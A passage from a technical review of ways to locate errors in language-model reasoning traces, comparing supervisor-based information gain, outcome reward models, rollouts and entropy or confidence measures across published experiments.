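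Conversely, an operation can be in the training data without the model having learned it, perhaps because the examples were rare or badly explained. The theorem doesn't apply to such an operation, because it is inside the span, but its steps may still have no gain. So even if both assumptions hold, you can't tell from a zero gain whether an operation was missing from the data or was present but poorly learned. Either case might call for more training examples.

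Compositional consistency is doubtful too. González and Nori asked GPT-4 for code to draw a circle inside a hexagon and a square inside the circle. The drawing was wrong when they asked for everything at once, and also when a single prompt listed the three shapes in order. It was correct when they asked for one shape per prompt and included the code so far. They show only one output for each method, from a model released in 2023, so this is only an illustration. It does suggest how a model might know every operation in a task and still fail to combine them. Under the theory, that failure would need some other explanation.

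### When the failure depends on the input

A model may be able to add two-digit numbers but not ten-digit ones. Ton and colleagues reply that the definition can cover this case by including the distribution of starting states. Addition could then be unidentifiable for p(X_0 | X_0 includes 10-digit numbers) and identifiable for smaller numbers. Their main definitions leave this dependence implicit to keep the notation simple.

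The evaluator has to compute the gain separately for each range of inputs. Suppose addition has an average gain of 1 bit on two-digit numbers and none on ten-digit numbers, and 90% of the questions use two-digit numbers. The overall average is then 0.9 bits, which looks good even though the model fails completely on the ten-digit questions.

The reply doesn't fit well with the idea of a span. If the primitive tasks are adding single digits and carrying, then ten-digit addition is a longer composition of the same tasks, and it is in the span of anything that covers two-digit addition with carrying. It is unidentifiable only if whole additions count as primitive. A model that gets each column right 99% of the time would get about 98% of two-column sums and 90% of ten-column sums right, even if it had learned every operation. Accumulated slips would make accuracy fall gradually with length rather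 than drop sharply at some point, so it is worth checking which happens before concluding that long addition is unidentifiable.

Ranges can also be too narrow. If an evaluator selects only the inputs that a model got wrong, every repeated mistake counts as an unidentifiable sub-task and the term no longer means much. The ranges that matter aren't always obvious in advance. In the 3x + 2y task, Llama-3-8B made errors mainly when one of x and y was large and the other small, a pattern that sorting questions by their largest number would miss. A reasonable compromise is to look for such patterns in one set of questions and compute the gains on another.

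## Measuring information gain with a trained supervisor model

According to the theorem, a step that needs an operation missing from training should have no information gain, and neither should any later step. To estimate the gain, Ton and colleagues train a second language model, the supervisor, to predict the gold answer from an unfinished trace.

### The procedure

1. Collect traces from the model under test, along with the gold answer to each question.
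2. Cut each trace after every step, and once before the first step. A trace with three steps gives four unfinished texts.
3. Add a marker to each text, followed by the gold answer. The marker tells the supervisor to answer immediately. The gold answer goes there even if the trace ended in a wrong one.
4. Fine-tune the supervisor on these examples.
5. On traces kept out of training, record the log-probability that the supervisor gives to each token of the gold answer, and take the mean. The gain of a step is the mean after it minus the mean before it.
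6. Average the gains over all the steps that belong to the same sub-task.
7. To judge individual steps, choose a cut-off on held-out data and flag every step whose gain falls below it.

If the gold answer has k tokens y_1 to y_k and q stands for the supervisor's probabilities, the gain of step j on one trace is

g_j = (1/k) Σ [log q(y_i | X_j, y_1 … y_{i−1}) − log q(y_i | X_{j−1}, y_1 … y_{i−1})].

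Steps 1 to 6 don't require individual reasoning steps to be labelled right or wrong, but step 7 does, because one can only choose a good cut-off by trying it on labelled steps. A calculator can supply the labels in arithmetic, but in other subjects someone has to write a few.

The theorem is about the log-probability of the whole answer, so dividing by k changes the scale. A gain of 0.3 per token is a total gain of 6 on a 20-token answer but only 0.3 on a one-token answer. Per-token gains are therefore not comparable across datasets with different kinds of answer. If answer lengths vary within a dataset, averaging per-token gains also gives short answers more weight per unit of information than the theory does.

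### One trace with invented numbers

The following log-probabilities are invented and continue the earlier example, in which the supervisor gave 335306 a probability of 1/16 after the question and 1/64 after the false product. The answer again consists of the tokens 335 and 306.

| Text the supervisor has read | 335 | 306, given 335 | Mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −1.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | |
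| + step 1: 3x = 153770 (wrong) | −1.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| + step 2: 2y = 181436 | −0.2 | −4.8 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| + step 3: 3x + 2y = 335206 (wrong) | −0.1 | −5.9 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

A cut-off of zero flags steps 1 and 3, although the addition in step 3 is valid. The first flagged step is the best candidate for the original error.

A step's gain depends on how much the supervisor could already predict without it, so a weaker supervisor could reverse the result for step 1. Suppose its initial values for the two tokens are −4 and −10, a mean of −7. The first three digits of the false product are correct, so the step might raise the first token's value to −2 and leave the second at −10. The mean would then rise to −6, giving the wrong step a gain of +1.

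### Usable information

In arithmetic, the exact information gain is zero at every step, so a positive estimate must measure usable information. V-information theory, which Prasad and colleagues take from Xu and colleagues, defines usable information precisely.

The V stands for a family of predictors, such as all the models one could get by fine-tuning a particular network. The entropy of Y given X, relative to this family, is the lowest cross-entropy that any of its members can reach when predicting Y from X. Written H_V(Y | X), it replaces ordinary entropy in the definition of information:

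I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the predictor gets no input. For step j of a trace, the corresponding gain is H_V(Y | X_{j−1}) − H_V(Y | X_j).

Every gain in the 3x + 2y task is zero if the family of predictors includes a perfect calculator, which can compute the answer without the steps, or if all its predictors are too weak to use anything they read. The supervisor has to fall between these extremes, and a sensible check is whether it shows a clear gain at steps known to be correct and necessary.

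For individual examples, there is a pointwise version. The information that x gives about y, when z is already known, is

PVI(x → y | z) = −log g′[z](y) + log g[z, x](y),

where g′ is a model trained to predict y from z alone and g is one trained to predict it from both. Ton and colleagues cite the work that introduced pointwise V-information when they define the gain for a single trace. They use one supervisor for both terms and train it on unfinished traces of every length.

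Prasad and colleagues had already used information gain to score how informative each step is, with the language model T5-large as the predictor. They score an entire trace by its least informative step. The main difference is that they measure information about the answer the model gave rather than the gold answer. A step that leads convincingly to a wrong answer can therefore count as informative. This is reasonable for judging whether a trace supports its conclusion, but unhelpful for finding why the answer is wrong.

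They tested the measure by planting useless steps in deductive arguments. It correlated with the presence of a planted step at 0.66 for verbatim repetitions, 0.68 for paraphrases and 0.67 for irrelevant sentences. The best alternative scored 0.83, 0.64 and 0.54. So usable information detects steps that make no progress quite well, although a direct check for repeated text works better for exact repetitions.

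### Why some estimates are negative

Neither the exact gain nor the V-information gain can be negative on average, as long as the family includes predictors that ignore the new step. Yet several of the published averages are below zero. One reason is that a trained supervisor only approximates the best member of its family. It may have had too few training examples or learned patterns that don't hold on new traces.

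The choice of traces can also make the average gain negative, even when the supervisor's probabilities are perfect. For example, a step might point to one of ten equally likely answers but be right only half the time. After reading it, a well-calibrated supervisor gives the indicated answer a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/18. The gain is +2.32 bits if the step is right and −0.85 bits if it is wrong. The average is +0.74 bits over all traces, but −0.85 bits over failed traces alone.

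Ton and colleagues report averages from failed traces in their first experiment, and apparently in their second. Those averages describe how much a step helps when the answer is wrong, which is a different quantity from the one in the theorem. Using failed traces makes errors easier to see, but readers shouldn't take a small negative value as a failed estimate of zero.

### Five operations on a list of numbers

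The first experiment used simulated models, so that the researchers knew exactly which step was wrong. Each question was a list of five whole numbers, and the solution applied five operations in order:

1. Swap the first number with the second and the third with the fourth.
2. Replace the first three numbers with their running totals and swap the last two.
3. Reverse the first three numbers and replace the last with the sum of the last two.
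4. Sort the list and multiply certain pairs.
5. Take differences between certain pairs and rearrange the results.

The first operation turns 83, 48, 14, 98, 25 into 48, 83, 98, 14, 25. The second gives 48, 131, 229, 25, 14, and the fifth gives 1403, 5725, 2304, 2075, 1872.

Each of the five simulated models had one corrupted operation. When corrupted, operations 1, 4 and 5 shuffled the list, while operations 2 and 3 added a random number from 10 to 99 to every entry. In four of the models, the error occurred at random half the time. In the third model, operation 3 failed exactly when the third number in operation 2's output, the running total of three numbers, was above 150. That number is 229 in the example, so the third model would fail.

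Ton and colleagues trained a separate supervisor for each simulated model, using GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The average gains on failed traces were as follows.

| Corrupted operation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **−0.014** | 0.010 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.013 | **−0.010** | −0.004 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.27 | **−0.002** | −0.003 | −0.003 |
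| 4 | 0.021 | 0.27 | 0.059 | **−0.004** | −0.002 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.033 | 0.083 | **−0.002** |

In every row, the gain first drops below zero at the corrupted operation (in bold) and stays close to zero afterwards, as the theorem predicts.

The table also shows why a low gain is hard to interpret by itself. A correct first step gained only 0.013 to 0.021, while a correct second step gained at least 0.19. The first step, swapping pairs, is presumably so easy that including it barely improves the supervisor's predictions. An evaluator who expected every good step to gain at least 0.03 would conclude that all five models failed at step 1. It is safer to compare a step's gain with that of the same step in another model or in successful traces.

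Because the corruption was random, a wrong step couldn't give the supervisor any new information. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the supervisor can detect when a step adds no information, but it doesn't test whether real models' mistakes add none.

### Why the rivals missed the third model's error

Ton and colleagues compared the supervisor with an outcome reward model and with rollouts done as in Math-Shepherd. The latter two located the errors of most of the simulated models, but not those of the third model. The table shows how well each method classified that model's individual steps.

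| Method | Accuracy | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Rollouts | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once the third model has written the output of step 2, it is certain to fail at step 3. The outcome reward model learned this, so its average predicted probability of success in failed traces fell from 0.13 after step 1 to about 0.000002 after step 2. That prediction was correct, because those traces were going to fail, but the drop wrongly identified step 2 as the faulty step when it contained no error.

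The rollouts had a more extreme version of the same problem. The tested model served as its own completer, so whenever the total was above 150, it made the same mistake in every completion. The success rate was therefore zero after every step, and the method flagged every step. A completer that could do operation 3 correctly would have succeeded after step 2 and failed after the corrupted step 3. Ton and colleagues ruled out using one because they wanted a comparison that didn't assume access to a more capable model.

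The supervisor does have an advantage of this kind, because it trains on gold answers and can learn to carry out operations that the tested model gets wrong. It also has to predict the numbers in the answer, and evidence that a trace will fail doesn't provide them. An outcome reward model only has to predict success or failure, so it can ignore the steps once anything else predicts the outcome.

The accuracy figures suggest that steps after an error were also counted as errors. Rollouts flagged every step and were right 60% of the time, so 60% of the scored steps must have counted as wrong. This fits five-step failed traces in which steps 3, 4 and 5 all count as errors, although only operation 3 was corrupted. It also explains the outcome reward model's false positive rate of 0.54, which is about the rate produced by flagging every step 2 and very few first steps. The supervisor's 0.96 therefore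 measures how well it detects that a trace has gone wrong, but doesn't show that it can recognise a valid operation on wrong numbers.

### Multiplying and adding with Llama-3-8B

The second experiment tested a real model, Llama-3-8B, on the 3x + 2y task. The model got 3x right on 80% of prompts, 2y on 98% and the total on 42%. The supervisor was another copy of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The figures for how the outcome reward model classified individual steps are from the first version of the paper, which Ton and colleagues released in November 2024.

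| Method | After 3x | After 2y | After 3x + 2y | Accuracy | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Rollouts | 0.068 | 0.059 | 0.00069 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The first three columns of numbers show the average gain for the supervisor, the predicted probability of success for the outcome reward model, and the share of successful completions for the rollouts. The gain is much lower at the addition than at either product, which agrees with where most of the errors were.

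Failures depended on the sizes of x and y, so the outcome reward model could predict them from the question, and its estimate stayed at 0.24 whatever the model wrote next. The rollouts often falsely flagged the two products, with a false positive rate of 0.86. Ton and colleagues say the outcome reward model did too, but it flagged only 7% of correct steps. Its main problem was that it flagged hardly any steps, and it missed 90% of the wrong ones.

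The rollouts contained a useful signal. Each estimate used ten completions by Llama-3-8B itself, and the success rate was low from the start because the questions were hard for that model. But the rate fell only slightly between the two products, from 0.068 to 0.059, and then almost to zero at the addition. Scoring each step by the change in success rate, instead of the rate after the step, would have pointed to the addition on average. With ten completions per step and success rates this low, that score would still have been useless on most individual traces.

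The supervisor's result is less conclusive than it looks. The averages seem to come only from failed traces, since the success rate after the final step is near zero even though 42% of all totals were right. The last step of a failed trace is wrong by definition, so flagging only that step would have caught about 73% of the wrong steps with no false positives, for an accuracy of about 88%. The supervisor caught 51% and had an accuracy of 76%.

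The gain at the addition could also be low because the supervisor can already predict the total. By then it has read both products, and it has trained on many questions of exactly this form. If it has learned to add two written numbers, even a correct total would give it almost no new information. Measuring the gain at step 3 in traces where the total was right would distinguish the two explanations. If the gain there is well above 0.027, the low figure reflects the errors. Otherwise, it reflects the supervisor's own ability to add. The published results don't include this comparison, and the false positive rate of 0.02 can't replace it because the correct steps in failed traces are all products.

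The gains don't rank the steps by accuracy, either. The first product was wrong in about a third of the failed traces and the second in about one in thirty, but the first had nearly three times the gain. Tripling a five-digit number is probably harder for the supervisor than doubling one, so the result is more useful to it. The model also made errors in the addition itself, with about 37 of every 100 traces having two correct products but a wrong total.

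### Word problems with every multiplication wrong

The third experiment used the GSM8K data in which GPT-4 had made every multiplication wrong. Ton and colleagues filtered the data so that every solution with a wrong answer contained both multiplication and subtraction, and no solution with a right answer contained either. The subtractions were always correct. A GPT-2 supervisor estimated the information gains. Because the operations came in a different order from one problem to the next, the researchers compared each step with the one immediately before it.

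| Method | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.99 | 0.026 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Outcome reward model (mean probability of success) | 0.46 | 0.024 | 0.38 | 0.013 |

The outcome reward model scored subtraction even lower than multiplication. The researchers intended this, because the answer is always wrong when a subtraction appears in the text. That correlation doesn't help the supervisor, which has to predict the answer itself rather than whether the answer is correct, and only multiplication had an information gain near zero. The researchers didn't run rollouts, because a completer that always multiplies wrongly would fail on any problem that needs multiplication.

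The average gain reported for subtraction, 1.06, is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Every solution that contains a subtraction also contains a wrong multiplication, and the theorem predicts zero gain for a subtraction that comes after the wrong multiplication. It makes no prediction for a subtraction that comes before, so whether the average conflicts with the theorem depends on which step usually comes first.

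Ton and colleagues print three of the rewritten solutions, and in all three the subtraction comes after a wrong multiplication.

| Problem | Wrong multiplication | Later subtraction | Does it use the wrong product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages left in a book | 12 × 2 = 46 | 120 − 58 = 62 | Yes, through the sum 12 + 46 = 58 |
| People at a board meeting | 40 × 2 = 134 | 40 − 16 = 24 | No |
| Free ice cream cones | 6 × 10 = 72 | 72 − 50 = 22 | Yes |

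The board meeting problem suggests how a step can have positive information gain after an earlier mistake. The room has 40 chairs for two people each, two-fifths of the chairs are empty, and the task is to find how many members attended. The wrong product, 134, is meant to be the room's capacity, but the solution never uses it again. The subtraction correctly gives 24 occupied chairs, which a supervisor only needs to double to get the gold answer of 48, so the gain should be positive. This is the case of separate branches from the previous section, in which the theorem's assumption fails but the supervisor still gives a sensible result.

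In the other two problems, the subtraction uses a wrong number, and neither 62 nor 22 helps the supervisor much in predicting the gold answers of 42 and 10. If most of the dataset looked like this, an average of 1.06 would be very surprising. Perhaps the printed examples are unusual and most subtractions come before the multiplication. The wrong numbers may also indicate the rough size of the answer, or some steps labelled as subtraction may be something else.

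The results for individual steps suggest that the correct subtractions were a mixture of low-gain and high-gain steps. The supervisor flagged steps that scored below a cut-off, which caught 95% of the wrong multiplications but also 62% of the correct subtractions, for an overall accuracy of 0.72. (The outcome reward model flagged everything and had an accuracy of 0.58.) If the flagged subtractions had a gain of about zero, the other 38% would need to average about 2.8 to bring the average for all subtractions to 1.06. One would expect this split if some subtractions came before the wrong product or didn't use it, and the rest depended on it.

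This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the paper gives neither the order of the operations nor the spread of the gains. To settle the question, one could split the subtractions into three groups: those before the multiplication, those after it that don't use its result, and those after it that do. If the last group still had a gain near 1, the theorem would describe the supervisor's behavior poorly. The experiment shows that averaging gains can avoid a false correlation that misleads an outcome reward model, but not that a supervisor can reliably recognize a correct subtraction in a single trace.

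The other operations provide no further test. According to the researchers' description of the filter, additions never appear in failed solutions and divisions can appear in both failed and successful ones, so many of the information gains for these operations come from solutions with no error.

### Natural errors in competition mathematics

The fourth experiment, which was not in the 2024 version of the paper, used PRM800K, which has human labels for individual steps. A GPT-4-based model wrote the solutions and made the errors in them on its own. Ton and colleagues again trained a GPT-2 supervisor, and used the labels only for evaluation. They couldn't include rollouts because the model that wrote the solutions was not public.

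| Method | Positive steps | Negative steps | Neutral steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.168 | 0.058 | −0.011 |
| Outcome reward model (mean probability of success) | 0.744 | 0.734 | 0.745 |

Information gain was about three times as high for positive steps as for negative ones, while the outcome reward model's averages were nearly the same for both. This is the best evidence that the approach works outside artificial settings.

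The negative steps still had a positive gain. Natural mistakes often contain something the supervisor can use, such as a sound method with an arithmetic slip. Neutral steps, which labellers considered correct but making no progress, scored lower than wrong ones. Ranking steps by gain and treating the lowest as errors would therefore flag restatements before real mistakes. This supports the view that gain measures progress more directly than correctness.

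To classify individual steps, the researchers dropped the neutral ones and used equal numbers of positive and negative steps. The supervisor flagged 84% of the wrong steps and 37% of the correct ones, for an accuracy of 0.74. The outcome reward model flagged 55% of the wrong steps and 18% of the correct ones, for an accuracy of 0.69. Ton and colleagues criticise earlier methods in their abstract for high false-positive rates, but in this experiment their own method's rate was about twice that of the outcome reward model.

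False alarms are more serious in practice because few steps in a typical trace are wrong. If one step in ten were wrong and the rates stayed the same, checking 1,000 steps would produce 84 correct flags and 333 false ones, so only about a fifth of the flags would be real errors. The outcome reward model would produce 55 correct flags and 162 false ones, so about a quarter of its flags would be real errors.

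This experiment is weak evidence for Ton and colleagues' further claim that information gain suits reasoning models that backtrack and correct themselves. The solutions come from a model that predates the current style of long reasoning. Labellers also stopped at the first negative step, so the labels can't show whether the gain becomes positive again after a model recovers from a mistake. The experiment groups steps by label and not by operation, so it doesn't test whether information gain can identify a missing sub-task.

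### Costs and limits

In a summary for general readers, Ton and colleagues describe the method as more cost-effective than current ones because nobody has to check every step. In the paper, they acknowledge that training the supervisor takes a lot of compute. Both can be true, since training a small model can cost much less than hiring mathematicians, but the method takes more compute than a single pass with an existing scoring model. Ton and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the training with examples in the supervisor's prompt.

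The amount of training text grows much faster than the length of the trace, because every cut produces a new training example that repeats the text before it. A trace of 150 steps with 30 tokens each has 4,500 tokens, but its 151 unfinished versions have about 340,000 in total. Training on a random selection of the cuts would take less computation, but the supervisor would be trained on fewer examples of each kind of step. A new model may also need a new supervisor, since different models make different kinds of mistakes. The researchers trained a separate supervisor for each of the five simulated models, even though these differed in only one operation.

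Information gain is less reliable for a single trace than when averaged over many. In the first version of the paper, Ton and colleagues note that a model can reach the right answer by luck even if it lacks a sub-task. Such cases should have little effect on the average gain, but they can make the result for an individual trace misleading. The high false positive rates on GSM8K and PRM800K are another reason to use the method to assess sub-tasks across many traces before trusting it on one.

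All four experiments were on mathematics, where answers are short and have one standard form, so the log-probability of the gold answer is a reasonable measure of whether the supervisor can produce the correct answer. If a question has several correct answers, or one answer with many possible wordings, a good step might make another correct answer or wording more likely and lower the probability of the gold answer.

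None of the experiments tested a real model whose training data was known to lack an operation. Llama-3-8B often adds correctly, so its trouble with 3x + 2y probably doesn't mean it never learned addition.

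## Reading progress from a model's own confidence

Measuring information gain takes a lot of resources because it involves training a supervisor model. But any language model can assign a probability to an answer placed after an unfinished trace, so an evaluator can use a frozen model, without further training. Scoring a ten-step trace then takes eleven passes through the model, which doesn't have to generate any text. If nobody knows the gold answer, the evaluator can instead measure how certain the model has become of some answer.

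### The gold answer's probability after each step

The calculation is the same as for the supervisor, except that it uses the frozen model's probabilities instead of the trained ones. The score ℓ_j is the mean log-probability of the gold answer's tokens after step j, and the gain of step j is ℓ_j − ℓ_{j−1}.

The frozen model can be the model under test or a separate one. The tested model's probabilities measure how the trace changed its predictions, but many commercial services don't provide these probabilities. A separate model needs only the text, but its scores also depend on its own ability to solve the problem.

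*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) uses a separate scorer, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, to avoid the bias of a model scoring its own reasoning. The study compared ways of training a related mathematics model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, raised its average accuracy from 40.5% to 51.9% but cut the average gain per step from 0.13 to 0.09. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 61.7% and the gain to 0.15. The study concludes that supervised fine-tuning often improves answers but lowers reasoning quality.

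The way it calculates the gain makes this conclusion doubtful. It measures the fall in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprise per token, and averages over the t steps of a trace. The intermediate terms cancel:

(1/t) Σ (PPL_{j−1} − PPL_j) = (PPL_0 − PPL_t)/t.

The score therefore depends only on the perplexity at the start, the perplexity at the end and the number of steps. If a model made the same total progress in 44% more steps, its score would fall from 0.13 to 0.09 even if its reasoning were just as sound. The study reports that fine-tuning did add redundant steps. In its medical experiments, the scorer was apparently the original model before fine-tuning, so it may have given higher scores to traces in its own style.

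Perplexity also gives uneven weight to equal improvements. A fall from 100 to 50 counts fifty times as much as a fall from 2 to 1, although both double the probability per token. A few questions with very high perplexity under the scorer can therefore dominate the average, which is a good reason to use log-probabilities.

Gain doesn't establish that a step is true, either. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* shows a medical trace in which a step relies on a false fact but still makes the right answer more likely. The paper therefore checks facts separately against medical textbooks.

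Two other methods use the gold answer's probability as a training reward and read it from the model they are training. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give a step credit only if it takes the score to a new high:

credit_j = max(0, ℓ_j − highest earlier score).

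This stops a model from earning rewards by lowering the probability and then restoring it, but it discards too much information for diagnosis. In the invented trace from the previous section, the score was −2.0 after the question and then −3.0, −2.5 and −3.0. No step sets a new high, so the correct doubling would get the same zero as the false product. An evaluator should therefore keep the plain differences in score between consecutive steps.

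The training results suggest that the signal is useful. Li and colleagues also penalised overlong traces, putting most of the penalty on low-gain steps. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the average trace length by 64% on five mathematics benchmarks and raised accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. But only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5, so an evaluator can't treat every low-gain step in a long trace as a failure. That percentage may not carry over to sub-tasks, because the steps were blocks of roughly equal length rather than single operations.

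*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) reports the most discouraging result for this approach. A frozen Qwen3-8B scored traces that a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, had written for nearly 5,000 MATH problems. The gold answer's cross-entropy soon levelled off and did not differ consistently between traces that ended correctly and those that didn't. The scorer often gave the gold answer a higher probability after an incorrect trace than after a correct one.

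It is too early to generalise from this result. The correct and incorrect traces came from different problems, and harder problems may have longer answers, whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Averaging over tokens would then make the gold answers to those problems look likelier. In Guo's formula, the answer also directly follows the unfinished trace, with no cue that it is time to answer, so the scorer's probabilities may mostly reflect how unexpected it was for the reasoning to stop there. A fairer test would compare right and wrong traces for the same question and put a phrase such as "Final answer:" before the answer.

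### Uncertainty when there is no gold answer

Without a gold answer, an evaluator can measure the entropy of the model's answers after each step,

H_j = −Σ p(a | question, steps 1 to j) log p(a | question, steps 1 to j),

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. It falls as the model concentrates on fewer answers, whether or not they are right.

Researchers obtain these probabilities in several ways. For multiple-choice questions, *Think or Not?* (2025) adds a prompt for the final answer after each step, reads the tested model's probability for each option, and tracks the probability of the correct one. Its printed formula for the gain in that probability has the sign reversed, so a helpful step would score below zero. For open questions, *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) samples five completions after each step and calculates the entropy of their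 answers.

Guo instead measures the scorer's uncertainty over all possible next tokens at each position in the answer. Measuring it at the second position requires giving the scorer the first token of the gold answer, so this version still needs gold answers unless they are one token long.

Some papers use "entropy" for a different quantity. *ETR* (2026) measures the model's uncertainty about the next token of its reasoning rather than its answer. A model may be certain of its answer but unsure whether to write "so" or "therefore", which means one kind of entropy can fall without the other.

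Answer entropy helps predict which traces will end correctly. In Guo's data, it fell steadily in correct traces. In incorrect traces, it stayed flat or rose in the subjects where the model did worst. In easier subjects, it fell but stayed higher than in correct traces. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* kept only the questions on which entropy fell at every step, 73.7% of the total. This raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points over random selection, compared with a gain of 2.2 points from selecting by entropy at the final step.

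In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) score a model's final answer by tracking its probability through the reasoning. After each step, they add "Final Answer:", run the model once and record the probability of the option it eventually chose. They average these probabilities, giving later steps more weight. They tested the score on four multiple-choice benchmarks with two open-weight models by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

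| Score | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the model's own answer, later steps weighted | 76% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Share of steps at which that answer was the favourite | 65% to 79% | 77% to 87% |
| Highest token probability, averaged over all the text | 53% to 59% | 48% to 54% |

Chance is 50%. The last row is a weak baseline because it mostly measures how predictable the wording was. The comparison with the second row is more informative, and it shows that the size of the probability matters as well as which option is most probable.

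These results are useful for deciding which answers to trust, but they don't locate errors. Yu and colleagues report that at the last steps, the model was nearly certain of its answer whether the answer was right or wrong. *Think or Not?* found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was more certain even before its first step on questions it later answered correctly. So entropy partly reflects how easy the question was.

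The evidence for using confidence to judge single steps is weaker. *InfoDensity* (2026) measured the change in entropy at each step with five models on the four parts of ProcessBench, where people have marked the first error. The change was too noisy to classify steps as correct or incorrect, although the overall shape of the entropy curve differed between correct and incorrect traces.

With five completions per step, sampling noise alone causes many apparent changes in entropy. If a model is evenly split between two answers and a step makes no difference, the entropy estimated from five new completions will still be lower than the previous estimate about 25% of the time.

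Entropy also doesn't show when a model switches answers. If a step moves a model from 90% confidence in one answer to 90% confidence in another, the entropy is the same before and after. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) captures the switch by recording the probability of every answer at each step, which takes no extra computation once an evaluator has the probabilities.

The published versions differ mainly in whose probabilities they use and whether they need the gold answer.

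| Source | Measured after each step | Whose probabilities | Gold answer needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* | Perplexity of the gold answer | A separate model | Yes |
| *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* | Log-probability of the gold answer | The model in training | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, on shortening traces | Log-probability of the gold answer | The model in training | Yes |
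| Guo | Entropy at each token of the gold answer | A separate model | Yes, for answers of several tokens |
| *Think or Not?* | Entropy over the possible answers | The model under test | No |
| *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* | Entropy of five sampled answers | The model under test | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Probability of the model's own final answer | The model under test | No |

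### When a model becomes surer of the wrong answer

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* states a condition under which falling entropy is a sign of progress. For step j, it compares the fall in entropy with the rise in the log-probability of a correct answer:

δ_j = H_{j−1} − H_j

Δ*_j = log p(correct | steps 1 to j) − log p(correct | steps 1 to j−1).

If a question has several correct answers, p(correct) is their combined probability, so a step loses nothing by favouring one of them over another. The assumption is that

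E[Δ*_j | δ_j > 0] ≥ ε_j > 0,

where ε_j is some positive number. In words, when a step makes the model more certain, it also makes a correct answer more likely on average. Individual steps can be exceptions, and the assumption places no condition on steps at which entropy stays the same or rises.

The definition of entropy does not guarantee this, as the paper proves with the example given earlier in bits. In that example, two answers each start at a probability of 0.5, and a step moves the correct one to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The figures below are in nats, the units of natural logarithms.

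| | Probability of the correct answer | Entropy | Change in its log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 0.69 | |
| After a step towards it | 0.9 | 0.33 | +0.59 |
| After a step away from it | 0.1 | 0.33 | −1.61 |
| Average after the step | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.51 |

The entropy after either step is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33, so the model always becomes more certain. The log-probability of the correct answer changes by log(0.9/0.5) or log(0.1/0.5), and the average of the two is −0.51. The average probability stays at 0.5, but the average log-probability falls because the logarithm falls more between 0.5 and 0.1 than it rises between 0.5 and 0.9.

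The same thing happens whenever the probabilities come from the model's own rollouts. For each question, the average probability of the correct answer stays the same from one step to the next, so the average log-probability cannot rise. The assumption can therefore hold only if the log-probability falls, on average, at the steps that don't reduce entropy.

This is plausible for a model that is usually right. Suppose it gives the correct answer 80% of the time, and a step either raises this to 90%, with probability 3/4, or lowers it to 50%, with probability 1/4. Entropy falls only in the first case, when the model has made progress. Now suppose the correct answer starts at 20% and a single wrong answer has the other 80%. If the step changes the leading answer's probability in the same way, entropy falls only when the wrong answer rises to 90% and the correct one drops to 10%, so falling entropy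 is a bad sign.

An unlearned sub-task can produce this second pattern. In the earlier example, the model that replaces "divide by 5" with "add 5" writes 55. It may then be almost certain that the answer is 67, in which case its entropy falls at the step where it failed.

### Tests on sixteen models

The paper argues that training determines whether the assumption holds. A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, some of which contains wrong reasoning. Its steps can therefore be informative about the answer it will give but not about the correct one. Post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, favours reasoning that leads to correct answers.

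To test this, the researchers ran sixteen open-weight models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters on GSM8K, SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and the algebra problems in MATH. Each model wrote one trace of at most 600 tokens per question. At regular points in the trace, the researchers sampled 16 completions and used the answers to estimate the entropy and the surprise at the gold answer. They then correlated the two within each trace. A positive correlation means the gold answer tends to become more likely as the model becomes more certain.

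Six of the models came in both a base and a post-trained version. The table shows their average correlations on two of the benchmarks.

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, post-trained | MATH, base | MATH, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
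| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

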